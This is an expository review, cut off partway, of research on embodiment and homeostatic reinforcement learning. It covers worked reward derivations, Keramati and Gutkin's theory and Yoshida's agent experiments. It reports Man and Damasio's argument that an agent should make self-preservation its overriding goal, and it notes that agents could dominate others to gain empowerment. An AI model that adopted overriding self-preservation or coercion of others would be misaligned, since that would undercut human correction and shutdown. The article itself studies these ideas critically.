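# Embodiment as a source of robust generalisation, self-maintenance and prosocial behaviour in artificial agents

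## What embodiment means and what is claimed for it

Embodiment means having a body or, more broadly, a place in a world that one affects and is affected by. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists also use the word for the idea that a mind depends on being embodied, so that an agent's body partly determines what it perceives and learns. This idea is decades old in artificial intelligence, but some neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have recently made it more specific. They argue that an artificial agent with a vulnerable body, which it must maintain to survive, will cope better with unfamiliar conditions, look after itself and come to care for others.

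An animal has to keep its temperature, energy and body chemistry within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, or it dies. Animals also cope with a changing world, and some look after one another. Researchers have begun to test, mostly in small simulations, whether the constant threat of death helps to explain these behaviours and whether it would have the same effect in a machine.

### A robot that must find its charger

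The experiments and much of the theory use terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A robot that carries parcels around an office building can illustrate these terms. Its battery drains as it runs, and the building has one charger.

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the robot's control program. Everything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the corridors, parcels, people and, by the usual convention, the robot's own wheels, camera and battery. At each time step, the agent picks an action, such as rolling forward, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. Suppose the designers give the robot +1 for every parcel it delivers and nothing for anything else. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks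 actions, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Learning changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

A state is a complete description of the situation, including whether the charger is plugged in. The robot never has that much information, a condition researchers call partial observability. Its camera shows one stretch of corridor at a time, so it has to act on what it sees now and what it remembers.

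What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and later rewards count more as γ approaches 1.

If the battery runs flat far from the charger and nobody comes, the robot is in a terminal state. No action leads out of it and every later reward is zero. Terminal states model death, though in most simulations the death is nominal because the program puts the agent back at the start and begins a new round.

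Discounting can determine whether such an agent maintains itself. Suppose the battery holds just enough charge for either one last delivery or the ten steps to the charger. Suppose also, to favour recharging, that a recharged robot would deliver a parcel on every step forever. The last delivery brings a return of 1, after which the robot shuts down permanently. Recharging brings no reward for ten steps and then 1 on every step, for a total return of γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is about 3.5, so the best policy is to recharge. At γ = 0.8 it is about 0.54, so the best policy is to make the last delivery. The reward contains no term for the battery in either case. A robot can therefore maintain itself purely because it needs power to deliver parcels, and this explanation has to be ruled out before attributing the behaviour to a built-in need to survive. The alternative is to reward the agent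 directly for keeping its charge near a preferred level, as designers of homeostatic agents do.

### Three senses of the word

*What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) lists six notions of embodiment in the research literature, ranging from any two-way influence between a system and its surroundings to the self-producing organisation of living cells. The argument about vulnerable agents depends on only three distinctions.

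The most familiar sense of embodiment is having a physical body. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, whose 1999 book helped to establish embodied cognitive science, held that intelligence requires such a body and cannot exist as an abstract algorithm alone. This definition excludes very little by itself, since, as Ziemke points out, chairs and tables have physical bodies too. The interesting cases depend on what the body is like. In 1998 Lund, Webb and Hallam used a small wheeled robot to model how crickets steer towards a sound. The robot's body differed from a cricket's in almost every other respect, but they set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the internal processing the robot needed to respond to the right frequencies.

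An agent has a viewpoint when it acts from somewhere inside its environment and perceives only what reaches it there. A program that moves through a simulated maze with a first-person camera has a viewpoint but no physical body. Stan Franklin argued in 1997 that software of this kind can be intelligent, provided it is an autonomous agent coupled to its surroundings. It is hard to say how much coupling is enough. Quick and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a system is embodied in an environment whenever each can perturb the other's state. Their own example is a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, which counts as embodied because the wind acts on the rock and the rock disturbs the wind. Requiring sensors and motors would exclude the rock, but Ziemke found it hard to say exactly what separates a sensor from any other way the environment can affect a system.

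The vulnerable-agent argument depends on a stronger sense of embodiment than either of these, in which the agent has a body that the environment can damage. An agent is embodied in this sense when its sensors, its actuators (the parts that move it) and its decision-making are all part of the environment, and the environment can change them. The standard picture in reinforcement learning places the robot's wheels and camera in the environment, where they can break, but leaves the policy outside, where only the learning algorithm can change it. An animal's decision-making has no such protection, since a drug or a blow to the head can change it. A designer could expose the parcel robot in the same way, for instance by letting a low battery slow its processor or letting heat corrupt its stored parameters. From here on, "embodiment" without a qualifier means this strong sense.

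An agent can be embodied in one of these senses but not another. A factory arm has a physical body, but when it wears out, a technician replaces it and the control software continues unchanged. A simulated creature has no physical body, but it may still be embodied if hunger dims its simulated eyes and weakens its simulated legs. Results about robots therefore do not necessarily apply to vulnerability, which can also be studied in simulation.

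*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes a different distinction, between external embodiment, meaning interaction with the world, and internal embodiment, the persistent modelling of one's own internal state. In people, the internal kind includes hunger, temperature and the other signals by which the body regulates itself. A machine would not have to copy this biology. Lasting signals for uncertainty, processing load and confidence could serve the same purpose, according to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a news release on the version of the work in *Neuron*. A chatbot with such signals would have internal embodiment even if nothing in its surroundings could harm it. This notion is therefore closer to interoception, an agent's sensing of its own internal variables, than to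 vulnerability.

### From Brooks to Man and Damasio

Early AI research treated intelligence largely as the manipulation of internal symbols. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked that approach in a series of papers around 1990. He argued that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and actuators, and that a robot can often sense the world directly instead of relying on an internal model supplied by a programmer. Pfeifer and others made similar arguments. According to *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, much of the field's interest moved from computers to robots and from stored knowledge to the loop between sensing and moving.

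Some claims from this period were already about generalisation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1996 that a neural network with no body, and so no up or down, front or back, faced overwhelming odds against generalising as people do. Networks without bodies have since generalised far more widely than his remark suggested, although it is debatable whether they do so as people do.

The robots of Brooks and Pfeifer had bodies and viewpoints, but damage to them was a nuisance to prevent, as it is for most engineers. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed to make use of it. They objected that the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals does not specify whose goals. They argued that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overriding goal, as living organisms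 do. They looked to soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials, some of which can detect damage across their surface or heal after a cut. An engineer would normally add armour or computing power, but Man and Damasio start "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability" (quoted in Nerdist).

They expected the machines to show equivalents of feeling, to function better across a range of environments, and to give scientists a platform for studying consciousness and intelligence. These are predictions in a perspective article. The second is an early version of the claim that embodiment leads to robust generalisation. They did not list care for others as a benefit.

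Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, developed the point about goals by imagining a machine that recognises threatening dogs correctly 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. The machine performs its designers' task very well but still seems to lack something basic, which Sims calls self-concern. A system has self-concern if, when disturbed, it tends to bring about states compatible with its own continued maintenance. Sims argues that in living things self-concern presupposes some form of embodiment. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, sketched a related architecture but did not build it. Kelkar thought it unclear whether machines could match human creativity, industriousness or morality without the aim of preserving themselves.

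A sceptic can ask "whose goals?" of these proposals too, because an engineer who programs a preferred battery level has chosen that goal. Sims acknowledges a version of the problem for simulated evolution, where the designers choose both the parameters and the measure of fitness. The best reply is probably that a robot with a flat battery stops, however it was programmed. But this reply is weaker for a simulated robot, because its designer also sets the conditions under which it dies.

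### The argument from mortality

Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument in a paper first published in October 2025 and later retitled. They observe that current AI systems struggle when conditions change and have no motivation of their own to protect anyone's well-being, whereas organisms adapt to change and protect well-being relatively easily. They attribute the difference to two conditions, using terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Being-in-the-world means that the agent is part of its environment. Being-towards-death means that the agent drifts towards terminal states unless it acts to counteract the drift.

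Their vocabulary is compact, and the parcel robot can illustrate it.

| Term | Meaning | In the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The power of certain states of the environment to alter the agent's sensors, actuators or policy directly | Dust blurs the camera; heat corrupts the control program |
| Integrity | The agent's ability to stay out of terminal states, given the present condition of those parts | With its wheels and camera as they are now, the robot can still reach the charger |
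| Health | The chance that integrity will last over a chosen period | The chance that the robot will stay able to reach the charger all week |
| Vulnerability | How far changes to those parts raise the chance of a terminal state | A cracked lens makes a flat battery twice as likely |
| Mortality | The existence of terminal states, together with a drift towards them | The battery drains even when the robot stands still |

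Christov-Moore and colleagues also use "homeostasis" broadly, to mean a policy's ability to maintain the agent's integrity over time, by whatever means. Physiologists use the word more narrowly, for keeping variables such as temperature within a viable range.

Their argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. An embodied agent drifts towards death. Its energy runs down and its parts wear, so an agent that does nothing ends in a terminal state.
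2. To last, it therefore needs a homeostatic drive, something that makes it act against the drift.
3. Over a long horizon, meeting today's need is not enough. The agent must also preserve its options, so that it can go on meeting needs later.
4. Preserving options in a changing world demands a causal model of the agent and its surroundings, one that still holds when conditions change.
5. Where other agents are present, what they do alters the options available, so the model has to include them.
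6. Helping those others can therefore pay, because a capable partner widens what the agent can bring about.

The authors derive their conclusion about generalisation from the demand for causal models, and their conclusion about care from the effect of other agents on an agent's options. For preserving options, they mostly use empowerment, which measures an agent's influence over its future. They mention the maximum occupancy principle, which favours varied future actions and states, as a similar objective.

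Mortality implies that something must counteract the drift, but a drive inside the agent is only one candidate. With γ at 0.9, the parcel robot recharges without such a drive, and a robot whose owner swaps its battery every night does not need to recharge.

The value of keeping options open depends on the surroundings. In a building where the charger never moves, one memorised route is enough, and a robot that took care to stay within reach of three power sockets would be wasting time. The paper likewise ties the need for a sophisticated world model to how complex the environment is and how fast it changes. Causal knowledge is also more useful in changing surroundings. A memorised route records only which turnings came before a recharge. A robot whose causal model represented that the charger works by supplying current could try a different socket if the charger were missing. Bacteria and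 slime moulds, which Sims counts among adaptive organisms, have vulnerable bodies but get by with far simpler means than causal models. If vulnerability pushes agents towards transferable models at all, it seems to do so only when they live long enough, in varied enough places, for the models to be worth building.

Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a mechanism by which vulnerability could promote learning. An embodied agent that models the world must also model itself, including how well its policy will keep it going. Changes in that forecast give it a signal of good or bad, which they call valence. A bad forecast that the agent cannot immediately improve amounts to stress, which signals that the policy or the world model needs revision. Suppose a locked fire door cuts the parcel robot's estimated chance of reaching the charger from 95% to 60%. The robot would loosen its old habits and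 explore more, then settle down once the estimate recovered. In their view, the same openness to change exposes an agent to harm and lets it grow. A young child's high sensitivity to its surroundings puts it in danger but also lets it become an adult who survives better. They consider this trade-off fundamental, and suspect that shielding simulated agents from all damage also removes their capacity for drastic change.

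They give two reasons to expect care for others. First, an agent that has learned to represent its own body could use the same ability to represent other bodies, so that its own welfare and another's come to overlap in its model. Second, they draw the boundary of the self around whatever the agent can reliably control. If a second robot reliably opens doors for the parcel robot, the parcel robot can count on the second robot's abilities, and keeping that robot in working order resembles maintaining its own wheels. But reliable control over another agent also describes domination, and they concede that one agent can increase its own empowerment by forcing another to serve it, which greatly reduces the other's empowerment. Whether helping or coercing benefits an agent more depends on the environment and the bodies involved. Designers can avoid this problem by adding another agent's deficit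 to an agent's own, which researchers call homeostatic coupling, but then the concern for others comes from the designer.

The paper proposes a framework, which it describes as the outline of a research programme, and reports no experiments of its own. It lists as an open question whether robust prosocial behaviour can come from embodiment alone. It suggests a test environment in which sensors could lose precision as damage accumulates, motors could weaken, joints could fail at random, memories could decay, and a low energy store could cut the computation available at each step. The paper also expresses the hope that shared vulnerability might help to align artificial agents with people, a further claim that needs its own evidence.

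### Generalising, adapting, surviving and helping

Each of the promised properties needs a measurable definition, and generalisation is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the parcel robot learns its job in twenty office buildings and then starts work in a twenty-first, where the charger is in the basement. The difference between the training conditions and the new ones is a distribution shift. If the robot finds the charger before its first charge runs out, it has shown out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning that it performs well under the new conditions without further training on them. If it runs flat and a technician has to rescue it four times before it learns the way, it has adapted, meaning that it has recovered its performance by learning from new experience.

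The promise that a machine will function across a range of environments could refer to either ability. Christov-Moore and colleagues rely on both, since transferable causal models would help on the first battery, while the stress signal and the sensitive child are about learning afterwards. Memory makes the two abilities somewhat harder to separate, because a robot with a fixed policy can still explore a new building, remember what it found and do better later. Experimenters can report performance at first contact separately from later recovery. The distinction matters in practice for a mortal agent, because it has to survive the first encounter to learn from it.

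Self-maintenance is action that keeps an agent's internal variables and working parts within the range it needs to keep operating. Experimenters can measure it by survival time, or by the share of time that a variable such as battery charge stays within bounds. Neither measure shows why the agent maintains itself. A robot that recharges so that it can deliver more parcels and a robot that is rewarded for a full battery may produce identical records as long as there are parcels to deliver.

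Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits another agent, whatever the motive. The parcel robot behaves prosocially even if it pushes a stranded robot to the charger because it will need that robot to open a door later. "Care", the word Christov-Moore and colleagues prefer, suggests more durable help, which continues when it disadvantages the helper and brings nothing in return. An experimenter can look for care by removing the benefit to the helper and watching whether the help stops.

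### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, asked whether physical embodiment is necessary for a cognitive system, sufficient for one, or both. The same question applies to each of the properties above. Embodiment is necessary for a property if no agent can have the property without it, so a single unembodied agent that generalises well would refute the claim that embodiment is necessary for generalisation. It is sufficient if every embodied agent has the property, so a single embodied agent that ignores a dying neighbour would refute the claim that embodiment is sufficient for prosocial behaviour. It is helpful if embodied agents show more of the property than otherwise similar unembodied agents do, and testing this requires a controlled comparison.

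Kadambi and colleagues claim that models need internal embodiment to reach human-level generalisation and prosocial alignment. Part of their evidence comes from point-light displays, in which a few dots suggest a human figure that people recognise effortlessly. One leading model mistook such a display for a constellation, and even the best models tested failed when the display was rotated by 20 degrees. However, these models date from 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than Gemini 2.0 without having a body. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to remove such failures, which makes the failures weak evidence that a body is required.

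*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the still stronger claim that physical limits, metabolic energy use and the coupling of sensing to movement are part of what intelligence is. Experiments can do little to test such a claim, because a defender could deny that a system without a metabolism was intelligent even if it passed every performance test.

Man and Damasio predict an improvement, so their claim is that embodiment helps. Christov-Moore and colleagues' claim is harder to classify, because they write in some passages that generalisation and care arise from the conditions of embodiment, and in others only that they may. Judging by its premises, their argument comes closest to claiming that embodiment is sufficient under certain conditions. A vulnerable body would produce these properties when combined with a long horizon, a changing environment, continual learning and other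 agents whose success matters to one's own. Some of these additional conditions, most obviously varied surroundings, could plausibly produce generalisation without a vulnerable body.

A fair test would therefore vary only vulnerability. Two copies of the parcel robot would have the same sensors, buildings and reward for parcels, but a flat battery would permanently disable only one of them. The experimenter would then move the charger and give both copies the same reason to look for it. In practice, vulnerability is hard to isolate, because a designer who gives an agent a body to look after usually also adds a sensor for its internal state and a new source of reward, and either could change how well the agent copes.

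## Agents rewarded for keeping their bodies in balance

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent gains reward when a bodily deficit shrinks and loses reward when the deficit grows. Many experiments on vulnerable agents use some version of this method.

The idea comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. His theory dominated the study of motivation until the 1950s, but it could not easily explain why animals eat before they run short of food, or why people work for money, which relieves no hunger by itself. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined Hull's drives with reinforcement learning in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), and set out their theory more fully in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). A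 learning agent comes to value whatever leads to later reward, so it can value money even though only food reduces its drive.

### From bodily need to reward

The theory starts from the internal variables that a body has to regulate, such as an animal's blood sugar or the parcel robot's battery charge. Each variable has a set point, its preferred value. The drive, D, is a single number that measures how far the variables are from their set points. It is zero when they are all at their set points and rises as they move away. The reward is the fall in drive from one time step to the next:

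r = k(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

Here Dₜ is the drive at time t, and k is a positive constant that sets the scale of the reward.

Suppose the parcel robot has one internal variable, x, its charge relative to the preferred level. The set point is then x = 0, and negative values are shortfalls. Let D = x² and k = 100, the choices that Yoshida (2025) made in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*. A "meal" that adds 0.1 to the charge has these effects:

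| Charge before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 9 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

The hungry robot gets nine times as much reward from the same meal as the nearly full one does, and the full robot loses reward by taking it. The first two rows differ because of the squaring; with D = |x|, both meals would earn 10.

Squaring also makes the agent cautious. At x = −0.5, a certain meal of 0.1 earns a reward of 9, while an even chance of 0.2 or nothing earns 8 on average. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a choice between two compartments with the same average payoff, and their agent learned to prefer the less risky one.

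For a body with several needs, Keramati and Gutkin raise each variable's deviation to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, one need can reduce the value of satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the hungry robot's meal still earns 9 if the robot has no other need, but only about 5.7 if a second variable is also 0.5 from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect to findings in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. The effect disappears if the designer just adds up the squared deviations, so the choice of formula changes what the agent does.

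Food also takes time to digest, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal uses taste and smell to estimate how a meal will affect its body. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. On this theory, they did not learn to peck the second key because they could not taste the water. The theory also explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nourishing but supplies no energy. A robot with a faulty battery gauge could make a similar mistake, since it would be rewarded for anything that raised the reading.

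### Why the reward keeps deviations small

Rewarding relief seems to invite an agent to starve itself so that it can enjoy eating. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this strategy does not pay if the agent discounts later rewards. The return, the discounted sum of all future rewards, is

G = k[(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …]

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in the same way all along the series gives

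G = k[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]

or, more compactly,

G = k[D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁], with t running from 0 upwards.

The agent cannot change D₀, its drive at the moment of choosing. Both k and 1 − γ are positive, so the agent can increase its return only by reducing the sum, its total future drive with later deviations counting for less. The policy that earns the most reward therefore also minimises discounted deviation. Keramati and Gutkin proved this for paths that end at the set point, and the same algebra applies to infinite paths as long as the drive stays bounded.

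At γ = 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the argument fails. Over T steps the intermediate drives cancel, leaving a return of k(D₀ − D_T), which depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. Suppose the parcel robot starts at x = −0.5 and has three steps in which to reach its set point:

| What the robot does | Charge after each step | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharges at once | 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 25 |
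| Waits, then recharges | −0.5, −0.5, 0 | 25 | 20.25 |
| Runs almost flat, then recharges | −0.9, −0.9, 0 | 25 | 9.61 |

A robot that nearly runs out of charge receives a penalty, then a large reward for recharging. Without discounting, the reward cancels the penalty, but discounting shrinks the reward because it comes later, so it no longer makes up for the penalty.

Keramati and Gutkin offer this result as a reason why animals discount the future. That explanation depends on brains rewarding *changes* in drive. If the robot instead received a penalty of 100 × D after every step, the total penalties for the three routes would be 0, 50 and 162 without discounting (γ = 1), and the robot would still recharge at once.

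The proof also doesn't show that the set point is a good one. It holds for any bounded function D, including one whose minimum is at a temperature that would melt the robot's wiring. It also assumes that the agent stays alive. If the agent dies, the series ends early, and the outcome depends on how the designer scores the terminal state.

An animal cannot learn that a body temperature is lethal by experiencing it. Keramati and Gutkin tested whether their agent could learn to avoid extreme states without reaching them. It started 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge of which actions were good, and moved one unit up or down on each trial. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. An agent moving at random usually turns back before it has gone far, and by then it has learned that moving away from the set point brings a penalty. However, when they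 ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. No deviation was fatal in the simulation, but a lethal limit of 60 units would have killed at least one agent.

### Acting ahead of need

Animals often correct for a disturbance before it arrives, which physiologists call allostasis. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, animals received a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

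Hull's theory cannot explain this behaviour, because an animal that warms up when nothing is wrong increases its drive. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the behaviour in a simulation where an agent could either warm up or do nothing at the signal. The program lowered the agent's temperature an hour later, and the agent learned to warm up beforehand.

For example, suppose the drive is the squared distance of x from its set point, and a cold spell is about to lower x by 0.5. An agent that does nothing has a drive of 0 now and 0.25 at the next step. An agent that first warms itself by 0.2 has a drive of 0.04 now and 0.09 at the next step. At γ = 0.9 the discounted totals are 0.225 and 0.121, so preparing is better. The proof requires the agent to discount the future, but if it discounts too heavily, with γ below 0.25 in this example, preparing is not worthwhile.

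Some theories define "allostasis" more narrowly. In Sterling's version, the body anticipates a demand by moving the set point, and the resulting deviation directly triggers the response. Keramati and Gutkin keep the set point fixed and attribute the preparation to learning. They therefore predict that an animal could learn an arbitrary preparatory action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold.

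Prediction can also justify letting one variable worsen temporarily. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fever, which raises body temperature above its usual level but helps to clear an infection. The agents in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) minimised a combination of deviation from internal balance and the effort of moving, and they planned ahead when resources were sparse.

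Keramati and Gutkin's original theory left out the fact that bodies run down by themselves. Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, pointed out that the internal state in the model stays fixed unless the agent acts. Such an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. The model also discounted rewards by the number of actions and ignored how long they took, so a meal one action away had the same value whether it took a minute or an hour to reach.

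Laurençon and colleagues made time continuous. In their model the internal variables drift even when the agent is idle, and extreme fatigue forces it to rest. The equivalence between reward and stability survives the change. If the agent earns reward at the rate at which its drive is falling, its return becomes

G = k[D₀ − ln(1/γ) ∫ γᵗD(t) dt]

The integral replaces the sum, and ln(1/γ) replaces 1 − γ. Like 1 − γ, ln(1/γ) is positive whenever γ is between 0 and 1. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) put an agent from a later version in a square world with two resources at fixed places. The agent learned to keep itself in balance without knowing at the start how its body or the world would respond to its actions. These models add the drift that Christov-Moore and colleagues treat as part of mortality.

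### Behaviour learned from bodily reward

Most early work on homeostatic agents used very small problems, with a few discrete actions and one to three internal states, as Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi noted in 2023. Naoto Yoshida and collaborators have since applied the theory to agents that control their own movements in detail.

Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, trained an agent to control its motors using only rewards that it could compute from its own bodily state. They compared several definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies and found that the change in drive worked best, probably because it is easier to learn from. As long as the agent stays alive, penalising it by its current drive at every step leads to the same best policy, as the derivation above implies. But the change in drive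 identifies useful actions much more directly. A hungry agent that eats at x = −0.5 receives +9 under this reward, whereas the penalty on current drive gives it −16 for the same step.

*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (*Neural Networks*, 2024), by the same team, extended the approach to agents that see through a camera. "Integrated" means that one agent learns to move, forage and choose between needs without a separate reward for each skill. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin describe whole-body movement as a side effect of controlling the internal state, because an agent has to move to get food. Agents can also learn to move from other rewards, as the parcel robot would if it received +1 per delivery, but homeostatic reward makes the value of the same food depend on the agent's condition.

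*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports less obvious behaviour in Crafter, an open-ended game environment. Agents that learned only to keep their internal variables in balance gathered food and water, attacked enemies and built shelters. The shelters are the most interesting result because a shelter provides no food and helps only by preventing later harm.

The body can also change an agent's habits when the reward rule stays the same. In *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis*, a research project report, Yoshida (2024) describes simulated agents that differed only in their metabolism and reproduced three long-term feeding patterns known from animal nutrition.

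The same project produced a real robot that used physical readings from inside its hardware as its internal sensations, which Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi presented in *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024). Yoshida describes it as the first real robot to develop behaviour from homeostasis. The work shows that homeostatic learning can work outside a simulator. Testing whether it makes a robot more capable would require training a second robot with the same sensors and a different reward.

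A hungry agent and an overheated agent should respond differently to the same scene, and an ordinary neural network has to learn this during training. In their work on "soft behaviour switching", *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) built an attention mechanism into the policy network so that the agent's internal state would influence which behaviour it used. They found that this helped the agent to learn. The result supports this network design for agents that already have bodily needs. It is not evidence about whether those needs help an agent under a distribution shift, because learning a training task more easily is different from generalising out of distribution or adapting to changed conditions.

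Yoshida's 2025 experiment, the source of the values in the worked example, shows how much an agent's information matters even when its needs stay the same. The agent has an energy level that falls by 0.05 on every step. It can rest or try one of three dispensers, only one of which contains food. A visit to the right dispenser has a 90% chance of adding 0.12. The food moves to another dispenser with a probability of 0.01. If the energy level leaves the range between −1 and +1, the agent dies and the program starts again.

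An agent that always rests starves in 20 steps. One that tries dispensers at random takes in 0.036 per step on average, so it starves more slowly. One that stays at the right dispenser and never rests eventually dies of overeating. To stay in balance, the agent has to eat on slightly under half of its steps and notice when the food has moved.

Yoshida compared agents that all faced this bodily problem. The simplest saw only its current energy level and did not survive long unless the food stayed in one place. Another agent also saw its previous action and had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It learned to search again whenever the food moved, and it survived much longer. It did even better when it saw its last four energy readings instead of one, presumably because it could then tell whether its last action had helped. But a conventional agent that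 received the latest reward as an input learned most efficiently. The need for food gave every agent something to learn, but it was not enough by itself, because the successful agents also relied on memory or extra information.

### The designer's choice of set point

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin object that in standard reinforcement learning the designer decides in advance what counts as rewarding. They present homeostatic learning as a way to avoid defining reward outside the agent's body. But someone still has to choose the set points and the shape of the drive, so a sceptic can still ask whether the goals belong to the agent or the designer.

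Rewarding an agent for keeping its body in balance leaves the designer less to specify, which is a practical advantage, but the designer still chooses the reward. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues describe the complexity of the reward as "outsourced" to the interaction between the body and its environment. In Crafter, for example, nobody had to write a reward for shelters.

One way to choose an agent's drive is to derive it from viability, the range of conditions in which its body can keep working. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) restates the goal of a self-stabilising machine as maximising its probability of surviving over many steps. Suppose that an agent in state x has a probability e^(−D(x)) of surviving the next step, where D(x) is its drive in that state. Its chance of surviving a series of states is the product of these probabilities, which is e raised to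 minus the sum of the drives, so keeping the total drive low is the same as keeping the chance of survival high. On this view, the designer can work out D by measuring how dangerous each state is instead of inventing it.

In a related argument about animals, Keramati and Gutkin treat drive as a measure of how improbable an internal state is for a member of the species, and suggest that evolution tunes both the set points and the shape of the drive. This is convincing for animals, since those with lethal preferences would have left few descendants.

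In a simulation, the reply holds only if the internal variable affects something besides the reward. In the test that started agents 30 units from their set point, an agent 61 units away only lost reward. The designers could have moved the set point to 20 and the agents would have settled there without harm, so viability did not determine the set point.

Yoshida's food dispensers are an intermediate case. The agent dies at −1 or +1, which rules out a set point of 2 and makes the middle of the range safer than the edges. An agent at −0.95 dies if its next attempt to eat fails. But a set point of 0.1 would probably keep the agent alive about as well as 0 does, and nothing about its body requires the drive to be exactly x².

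Physical hardware constrains the designer more. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, trained a four-legged robot with rewards that discourage overheating its motors, because hard work can heat them enough to trigger a protective shutdown. If the designers had set the temperature limit in the reward too high, the robot would have learned to run hot and the motors would still have shut down. But a maximum safe temperature does not imply a single preferred temperature below it.

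An experimenter can test how far the need to survive determines a set point by changing the set point in the reward and retraining the agent with the same body and environment. If the retrained agent dies sooner, the body constrained the choice of set point. If it behaves differently but lives just as long, the original set point was partly the designer's preference.

Viability also does not determine how much an agent's other goals should matter. Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, and leaves social rewards and the appeal of novelty as open problems. A parcel robot with only a homeostatic reward would have no reason to deliver anything, and could stay beside its charger. Adding a second reward can disturb the balance. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating, especially tasty food earns a fixed bonus on top of the reward for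 reducing drive. In their worked example, a bonus of 10 for each meal of 0.1 has the same effect as moving the set point from 0 to 0.5, so the agent keeps eating well past the level its designer intended.

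## Agents driven by entropy and control over the future

A parcel robot with a purely homeostatic reward could stay parked beside its charger forever. Some designers drop the set points and instead reward an agent for the variety of its future behaviour, or for its control over its future. Such an agent still has a reason to recharge, because a flat battery would end both. Christov-Moore and colleagues rely on such objectives when they argue that a mortal agent must preserve its options.

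### Entropy as a measure of variety

Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable a set of possibilities is. It builds on the surprise of a single event, which is −ln p for an event of probability p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A certain event has a surprise of 0, an event with a 25% chance has a surprise of 1.39, and an event with a 1% chance has a surprise of 4.61. Entropy, H, is the average surprise:

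H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the parcel robot reaches a crossing with four exits.

| How the robot chooses | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Each exit 25% of the time | 1.39 |
| Three exits equally often, the fourth never | 1.10 |
| One exit 97% of the time, the others 1% each | 0.17 |
| Always the same exit | 0 |

Entropy over n options is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals ln n nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

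### The maximum occupancy principle

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents act to occupy as much as they can of the space of possible future actions and states. In this account, agents seek food only because it lets them keep moving.

An agent occupies more of this space when it takes a less likely action or reaches a less likely state. Its reward at each step is therefore a weighted sum of two surprises:

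r = −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s, a)

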